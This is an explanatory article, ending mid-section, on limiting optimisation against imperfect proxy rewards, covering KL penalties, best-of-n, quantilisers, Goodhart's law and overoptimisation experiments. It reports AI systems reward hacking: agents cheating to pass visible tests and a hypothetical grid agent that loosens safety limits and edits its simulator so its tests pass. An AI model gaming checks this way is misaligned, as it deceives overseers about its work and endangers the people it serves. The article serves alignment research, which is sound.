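# Limiting optimisation against a proxy objective: KL penalties, early stopping, quantilisation and best-of-n selection

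## What it means to optimise a proxy weakly

Limited optimisation, or mild optimisation, is a family of methods in AI safety for training or steering a system by an imperfect score without driving that score as high as it will go. Developers can seldom write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they choose something measurable that roughly tracks it. A system optimised hard enough for that measure tends to find ways of scoring well that nobody wanted. One response is to build a better score. Limited optimisation instead keeps the same score and restricts the search, for instance by penalising departures from a trusted starting point or by ending training early. It is difficult to choose the right amount of restraint, because with too little the system can still exploit the score's errors, and with too much it hardly improves.

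### Proxy reward and true reward

Suppose the managers of a call centre want callers' problems solved but can't easily measure whether they are, so they pay staff a bonus based on the number of calls closed per hour. Calls closed per hour is the proxy reward, the measurable score that somebody optimises. Solved problems are the true reward, what the managers actually want. A small bonus probably increases both, since staff waste less time between calls. If the bonus dominates their pay, staff start cutting off callers with hard problems, so they close more calls but solve fewer problems.

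*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The team paid labellers to pick the best of several summaries, then optimised the model against a score that predicted those picks. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The instructions told labellers to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which a labeller in a hurry can check for very quickly.

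The copying had some value. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only imitated human-written examples. So the proxy reflected accuracy, which was one part of the true reward, but missed another part. The score was also a proxy for the labellers' choices, which were themselves a proxy for what the researchers wanted.

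Proxies also include ratings by an AI judge and automatic checks such as unit tests for code (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). A unit test covers only what its author thought to test, even though it looks more objective than a labeller's opinion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's submission, 33% cheated. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true reward.

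### How developers optimise a language model against a proxy

A policy assigns a probability to each possible output. For a language model, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every complete response. The reference policy is the trusted or initial policy that optimisation starts from, usually a model already trained to imitate good human-written examples.

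To get a score, developers often train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They adjusted the network until the gap between its two scores matched the log odds of the labellers' choice. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring summary, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. For that reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. A high score means that the response would probably beat others in a comparison if it resembles the responses that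 labellers compared, but the score doesn't indicate whether it does.

Reinforcement learning then changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes the response's tokens more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. This cycle repeats many times. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model, while the policy produced 2 million responses during training. The optimiser therefore queries the reward model far more often than people check it.

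Weak optimisation can still bring large gains, which developers would lose if they gave up on the proxy altogether. In experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples, the figure was 43%.

Best-of-n is simpler and changes no weights. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. At n = 1 this is the reference policy, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

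### Density ratio and KL divergence

Limiting how far a policy moves requires a measure of distance. The basic quantity is the density ratio, which is an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is a fair coin and optimisation turns it into a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The density ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for heads and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for tails.

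The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, weighted by how often the new policy produces each output. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the coin:

KL = 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

An unchanged coin has a divergence of 0, and a coin that always lands heads has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. The divergence is infinite if the new policy can produce something to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Reversing the direction changes the result: the divergence from the 90% coin to the fair one is 0.51.

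KL divergence adds up over a sequence. Ten independent flips of the 90% coin have a KL divergence of 3.7 nats from ten fair flips, but the density ratio for ten heads in a row is 1.8^10, or about 357. So the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio, can be modest even when the ratio is very large on particular outputs.

In one task, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful tone, and they steered the KL divergence towards 10 nats. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so the average was about 0.42 nats per token, only a little more than for the coin. Over the whole continuation, 10 nats corresponds to a typical density ratio of e¹⁰, or around 22,000.

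### The principle and its handles

The case for limiting optimisation is that a proxy is trustworthy mainly on behaviour like that on which people built or checked it, so optimisation should not carry the policy far from such behaviour. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons of the reference policy's summaries has to extrapolate when it scores other kinds of summary. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as moving the policy into regions where the evaluator had little training data and superficial marks of quality dominate the score. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same reason for their penalty on KL divergence, which was meant to stop the policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked a trusted score alongside the proxy and found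 that the trusted score rose at first and later fell as the policy moved away.

The principle depends on the proxy being roughly right near the reference policy, which is not always the case. If the labellers made a mistake in their original comparisons, as they arguably did with copied sentences, staying close to the reference policy does not correct it.

Keeping a model close to ordinary text does not guarantee acceptable text. In one of the GPT-2 experiments, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated continuations while still holding the model to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the opening passage. The team was asleep during the run and noticed only when training had finished.

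Developers can apply the principle through several handles, each of which sets the optimisation strength in its own way:

- A KL penalty subtracts from the proxy reward an amount that grows with the policy's distance from the reference policy, and its coefficient β sets how steeply.
- A stopping time ends training after a chosen number of steps, before the policy has moved far.
- The number of samples in best-of-n caps how rare an output the proxy can pick out, since every candidate still comes from the reference policy.
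- A quantile q makes an agent choose at random, by the reference probabilities, among the top fraction q of actions as the proxy ranks them.
- An aspiration level sets a score that counts as good enough, so that the agent has no reason to look for more.

Each method has a parameter that limits how strongly the proxy is optimised, but the principle of optimising weakly does not determine its value. To set it, someone has to know, or guess, how far from the reference policy the proxy stays reliable.

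### Two origins

The KL penalty used in language models comes from earlier work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network that had learned to continue melodies from 30,000 songs. Its tunes wandered, and 63% of its notes fell in stretches of excessive repetition. The team wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key and resolving large leaps, but they knew that these rules didn't fully capture what makes a good tune. They therefore used KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. The prior was a frozen copy of the original network. The excessive repetition almost vanished, and listeners rated the new melodies significantly higher than the old ones.

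For comparison, the team trained another version on the rules alone. It drifted so far that the original network gave the new version's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what notes picked at random from the 38 options would get.

A follow-up experiment on drug-like molecules was less successful. Jaques and colleagues noticed that the model could exploit the reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N", or by writing a long chain of carbon atoms, and they added penalties for both. The finished model produced a higher share of valid molecules than the original network, 35.8% against 30.3%, but they were simpler and heavy in carbon. Their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though the reward included drug-likeness. Part of the explanation was that carbon was already highly likely under the original network, so keeping the model close to that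 network did little to discourage it.

Three years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to rewards learned from human choices. They also showed that without the penalty, a model asked for positive text produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which scored well with the sentiment classifier that served as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents a KL penalty against a reference policy as a typical part of learning from human feedback, on the grounds that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit its errors.

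The other origin is theoretical work on agents much more powerful than any that existed at the time. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantiliser, which uses the quantile handle. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement from November 2015, gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that takes the highest-scoring plan might cause one. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions, for instance weighted by how likely a human is to take them, and picks at random from the best-scoring part of it. Taylor proved that choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much expected damage as following the distribution itself. By 2016 researchers at the institute were using the name "mild optimisation" for the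 broader aim of agents that do a job well without pushing it to extremes.

Both lines of work measure departure from a reference policy, but for different reasons. In fine-tuning, the score is believable near the reference policy, so a developer who relies on this argument has to know something about the proxy's accuracy. In Taylor's argument, the reference policy's behaviour is ordinary and so seldom disastrous. Her bound holds however wrong the score is, provided that the reference behaviour carries little expected harm, so a developer who relies on it has to know something about how safe that behaviour is.

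### Reward hacking in late 2026

Reward hacking remains common in current systems. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google DeepMind's November releases, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the worst results from the same tests were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests cover finished models and do not show how hard each developer optimised against which proxy, so they cannot show how much of this variation comes from restraint in training.

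## Why pushing harder on a proxy can lower true reward

Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong when people optimise a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording specifies how much optimisation is too much, or distinguishes a proxy that merely helps less from one that makes things worse. The case for limiting optimisation depends on that distinction, because if true reward keeps rising with optimisation strength, however slowly, a developer who stops early only gets less of it.

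### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail. A basketball coach who picks players by height illustrates most of them.

- **Regressional:** the proxy is the true reward plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks favourable noise. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player.
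- **Extremal:** hard selection reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the true reward go together because of a common cause, so raising the proxy does nothing for the true reward. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.
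- **Adversarial:** an agent with a different goal manipulates the proxy, like a player who lies about his height. Gao and colleagues thought their models of 2022 too weak for this and warned that their results might not extend to stronger ones. The agents in Vaid's experiments, which cheated to pass visible tests, come closer to it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. Regressional failures look easier to anticipate, and the mathematics of the simplest case shows why.

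### Normal noise is no reason to hold back

Call the true reward V, the error X and the proxy reward U = V + X. Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected true reward of an output with proxy score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If V and X have equal variances, an output that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. Extreme values of a normal variable are so rare that a high total most probably comes from two moderate parts. When both variances are 1, the combination V = 2 and X = 2 is about 55 times as likely as V = 4 and X = 0.

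The proxy score is therefore twice the expected true reward. But a higher score still predicts a higher true reward: a score of 8 predicts 4, while a score of 4 predicts 2. This remains so if the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, although a score of 4 then predicts only 1. Independent normal noise makes optimisation less efficient but not harmful, however strongly the proxy is optimised.

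*Embedded Agency* suggests using Bayes' rule to correct regressional error, which here means shrinking each score by the factor in the formula. If all outputs have equally noisy scores, shrinking doesn't change their order, so the optimiser picks the same one. If some scores are noisier than others, the choice can change, because an output with a reliable score of 3 may then rank above one with an unreliable score of 4.

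A weak correlation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring outputs does not by itself show that optimisation has gone too far. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that in the normal case this correlation falls towards zero as the score threshold rises, even while expected true reward grows without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law. With both variances at 1, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs and about 0.13 among those that score above 10.

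They also dropped the assumption of independence. If V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, the slope becomes (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c). It stays positive whenever the true reward varies more than the error does, but otherwise it can turn negative. For example, if Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of proxy reward lowers true reward by a quarter of a unit. The relationship is still a straight line, so an intermediate strength of optimisation is never best. A developer should optimise as hard as possible if the line rises and discard the proxy if it falls. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the four-part scheme, denies that the regressional variant is Goodhart's law.

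### Heavy-tailed error

The outcome changes when extreme errors are common. An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, meaning that e^(sx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and bounded errors are light-tailed, while log-normal and power-law errors are heavy-tailed. Fewer than 1% of normal draws that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. For a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x³, about half of the draws above 4 also exceed 5.

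Suppose, for example, that half of all outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of −1. The developer keeps only outputs with a proxy score of at least t. The proxy score is the true reward plus an error, so a good output needs an error of at least t − 1 to pass, and a bad one needs at least t + 1. The table gives the share of good outputs among those that pass, for three kinds of error.

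| Threshold t | Normal error, variance 1 | Exponential error, P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ | Power-law error, P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.2% | 88.1% | 96.4% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 88.1% | 51.5% |

As the threshold rises, the two extra units of error that a bad output needs become increasingly unlikely if the error is normal. If the error follows a power law, they make almost no difference, because an error that reaches 99 quite often reaches 101 as well. In the power-law case, the best threshold is 2, which keeps about half of the outputs. At a threshold of 100, the developer keeps one output in a million and gains almost nothing over picking at random. The exponential distribution is the borderline between the normal and power-law cases.

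*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward of outputs with U ≥ t returns to its unselected average as t grows. The true reward V and the error X must be independent, and V must have a finite mean. X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed. This means that when the sum of two draws of X is enormous, one of them almost always accounts for it. The tail of V must also be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Expected true reward instead grows without bound if X is independent of V, V has no upper limit, and the tail of X thins out faster than an exponential's, so that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

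Kwa and colleagues call the failure "catastrophic Goodhart", but if the error is independent of the true reward V, it cannot leave the developer worse off than no selection. For any fixed error x, selecting outputs with a proxy score of at least t keeps those with V ≥ t − x, which cannot lower the average of V. Pushing too hard therefore loses only the gains from moderate selection. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this useless overoptimisation the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful overoptimisation the strong form. In their analysis, which form occurs depends on the tail of the error.

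### When the error depends on the true reward

To apply these theorems, a developer would need to know how often the proxy makes errors larger than any in the data. Kwa and colleagues had an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed error. If error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, overoptimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues had seen a trusted score fall under hard optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent, but they allow for others, for example that the reward models in the earlier experiments had heavier tails than the open ones.

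There are good reasons to doubt that a proxy's errors are independent of the true reward. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay on the same model, considers plans for AI safety research that a human judge rates. Ambitious plans can do more good or harm than modest ones and are also harder to judge, so large errors and large effects go together. A reviewer of the essay went further, arguing that the usual link between a plan's rating and its quality breaks down completely if the plan cleverly manipulates the judge. We should not expect that kind of error to act like random noise. The essay also concedes that real training differs from keeping everything above a threshold, because the learning algorithm has its own biases.

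A proxy that is right on average can still mislead if the size of its errors depends on the true reward. Suppose a judge rates good outputs accurately but bad ones erratically, so that an output with a true reward of −10 is equally likely to score 100 or −120. Its average score is −10, which is correct, but a developer who keeps only outputs scoring above 90 will keep about half of these bad outputs. If excellent outputs are far rarer than overrated bad ones, such strict selection can give worse results than picking at random.

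The problem can occur even when errors are light-tailed. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true reward V is normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has normal error with variance 4. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected true reward as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because the better outputs in that range are more likely to score very high. In either case, true reward stops growing.

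Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which true reward falls to its minimum. In their case, true reward is never negative, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest where true reward is smallest. If the probability that the error exceeds x falls as 1/x², doubling a high threshold on the proxy cuts expected true reward to a quarter. If the probability falls as 1/x³, doubling the threshold cuts it to an eighth. The lighter tail lowers true reward more here, so a developer can't rank proxies by their tails alone.

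### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

Error also depends on true reward when the proxy omits something people value that competes with what the proxy measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a limited resource forces trade-offs among them. The proxy rewards only some of them.

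Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the agent could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below 0. True reward is then 16 and proxy reward is 2. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it reaches 5 on every attribute, where true reward peaks at 20 and proxy reward is 10. Fully optimising the proxy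 takes revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and the others to 0. Proxy and true reward are then both about 14.1, which leaves true reward lower than it was at the start.

A loss of this size is not inevitable, since the omitted attributes might matter little at their minimum. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss, which is that the set of feasible states at or above any given level of true reward must be closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, complete optimisation of the proxy ends below any given level of true reward if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one common reason the condition holds.

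Real systems may not fit the model, which assumes a fixed proxy that ignores some attributes entirely. A score learned from human choices usually reflects most attributes to some degree, as Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation score partly reflected accuracy. The model also assumes that the agent optimises until it reaches the resource limit. A system with plenty of spare resources could improve on the proxy for a long time without reducing the other attributes.

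In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, weak optimisation is safe only if the developer knows which attributes currently matter most and how the agent pursues them. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true reward per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the agent wastes nothing, then small enough improvements in the proxy also improve true reward. As the agent spends more on those attributes, their sensitivities fall, and the designer has to revise the proxy or switch the agent off. If the agent may waste resources, the guarantee no longer holds, because the agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. In that worst case, the designer's best option is to switch it off immediately.

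### A capable maximiser and a constrained one

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to make full optimisation safe. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that depends only on outcomes. They compare its performance with two baselines. The first is the best policy that someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. A robot running such a policy falls over and lies there, doing nothing useful but causing no harm. The second is the result of maximising a reward function chosen with the same lack of knowledge, which a capable agent would do by rearranging the world into some arbitrary state. They assume that the second baseline is far worse than the first, and they call performance catastrophic if it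 falls below a safety threshold set between the two.

One illustration is an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would probably fail to get these changes accepted, but this one succeeds, and the outage count improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows.

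Their first theorem sets a minimum on the information about true reward that the proxy must contain if full optimisation is to stay above the safety threshold:

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coins. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a probability equal to the average true reward in the arbitrary world plus half its standard deviation. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits, and if p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, which is a manageable size. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real figures are vastly larger. Describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, they say,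 and the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes in case the first ones proved unattainable. The theorem's practical importance depends on these estimates, which nobody has measured.

The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. This is false of any real preference, and reward models work only because the reward of one outcome is informative about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells that share a reward, but it still allows no generalisation between cells. True reward must also be independent of which outcomes the agent can attain, and the designer must fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In practice, developers revise proxies, and many objectives judge actions as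 well as outcomes.

A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a constrained agent that maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a reference distribution over the best uninformed policies. This is a KL penalty with β = 1/λ. If those policies are not all equally good, then for any information budget, however small, the agent can beat the harmless baseline with some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero. The theorem does not cover every proxy, and it gives no method for finding λ and no minimum size for the gain.

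The proof shows that as λ rises from zero, true reward initially changes at a rate equal to its covariance with proxy reward across the reference policies. Marklund and colleagues make this covariance positive by choosing a proxy that consists of the true reward, scaled down, plus independent noise. If the covariance is negative, even slight optimisation lowers true reward. A developer can estimate its sign by having trusted judges rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. This indicates whether slight optimisation would help, but the sample contains little information about how far the improvement would continue.

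## How true reward rises and then falls in experiments

To find where the improvement ends, researchers have to optimise policies to many different strengths and measure true reward at each. Stiennon and colleagues did this by training summarisation policies against the same reward model with different KL penalties, then having human labellers compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, although the reward model predicted otherwise. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for the stage when proxy reward still rises while true reward falls.

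The turning point depended on the proxy. The team also used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

Fitting a curve requires many measurements, and human comparisons are too expensive to use for all of them. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labellers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Its score, called the gold reward, is trusted to stand in for the true reward and is not available to the optimiser. They labelled the response with the higher gold reward as the better one in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

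They then optimised policies from OpenAI's GPT-3 family against each proxy, on a broad range of written instructions. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and some used one with 6 billion. They used both best-of-n and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods, gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while proxy reward kept rising.

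One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

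Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward, measured in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly it erodes. The team chose these forms by trying several and did not derive them from theory. The reinforcement learning form cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The team settled on the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where the extrapolated curves predicted the new results well.

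Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

The table below illustrates best-of-n with invented values, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The KL divergence for each n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

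| KL divergence (nats) | Number of samples n | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | about 19 | 0.73 |
| 4 | about 147 | 0.80 (peak) |
| 8 | about 8,100 | 0.66 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat around the peak. Stopping at half the KL divergence at which true reward peaks loses 9% of the gain and avoids most of the sampling, while going to twice that divergence loses 17%. If this form holds, a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should stop early.

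The peak is harder to locate for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n because its position depends exponentially on a/b. The peak is at about 55 nats if a/b is 3 and about 99 nats if a/b is 3.3. A 10% error in the ratio therefore moves the peak by about 80%, compared with 21% for best-of-n.

There is some evidence from human ratings for the shape of the early part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied weak optimisation, treating it as a reweighting of a fixed pool of outputs towards high proxy scores. They proved that the gain in human-rated quality is approximately A√KL + B × KL when the KL divergence is small. This is the same shape as the best-of-n curve, with a = A and b = −B. The first coefficient is

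A = √2 × (correlation between proxy and human rating) × (standard deviation of human rating).

If the correlation is 0.5, for example, the first term gives a gain of 0.22 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.1. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items in datasets of rated summaries, translations and stories, then predicted the gain on the remaining items. Their predictions were more accurate than those from A alone. They checked the formula only up to 0.1 nats, far below the peak in the table, so their results do not show a fall.

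Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different variants of Goodhart's law. They attribute part of the shortfall in a to regressional Goodhart, which slows the rise in gold reward, and most of b to extremal Goodhart, which makes gold reward fall.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed almost constant and b fell as the proxy grew, so true reward reached a higher peak at a larger KL divergence.

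More data also raised gold reward and reduced the later decline, although the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for a more exact rule for how peak gold reward grows with data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and found the best n up to 8,192 for each proxy. The peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M, though plain ln M fitted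 almost equally well. The pattern held when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

A theorem in the same work suggests how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no policy with KL divergence K can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the bound. Ten times as much data raises the useful KL budget by at most about 2.3 nats. This does not give a developer an actual budget, since nobody knows p for a real task. The theorem also explains why gains level off but not why they fall. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of gold reward from the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers expected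 gold reward. Ordinary reward models come with no such guarantee.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

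Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked and declined at much higher KL divergence in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Best-of-n chooses among the reference policy's outputs, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of 10 nats would therefore be loose for best-of-n, since it allows about 60,000 samples, but might stop reinforcement learning well before its peak.

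KL divergence counts every change in the policy, whether or not it affects reward. For example, switching from American to British spelling moves a policy away from the reference policy without making its answers better or worse. A very small change in the right place can also greatly alter behaviour.

The methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers gave similar ratings to PPO and best-of-n summaries with the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policy was further from the reference policy. The match was looser in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n,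 and that researchers monitor KL divergence during training partly because a very large value can indicate a bug.

Real training can also raise reward less than theory suggests at the same KL divergence. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, its reward-model score rose about half as much as it would have with ideal reweighting.

The size of a KL figure also depends on whether it is measured per token or per answer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the logged KL divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. Training software often logs an average per token, and 0.007 nats per token would add up to 3.5 nats over a 500-token answer. A KL limit from one project is therefore useful in another only if the method, task and unit all match.

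### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the density ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. A coefficient β controls how far the policy can move, as in a KL penalty. There is no separate score to exploit, so one might expect overoptimisation to disappear.

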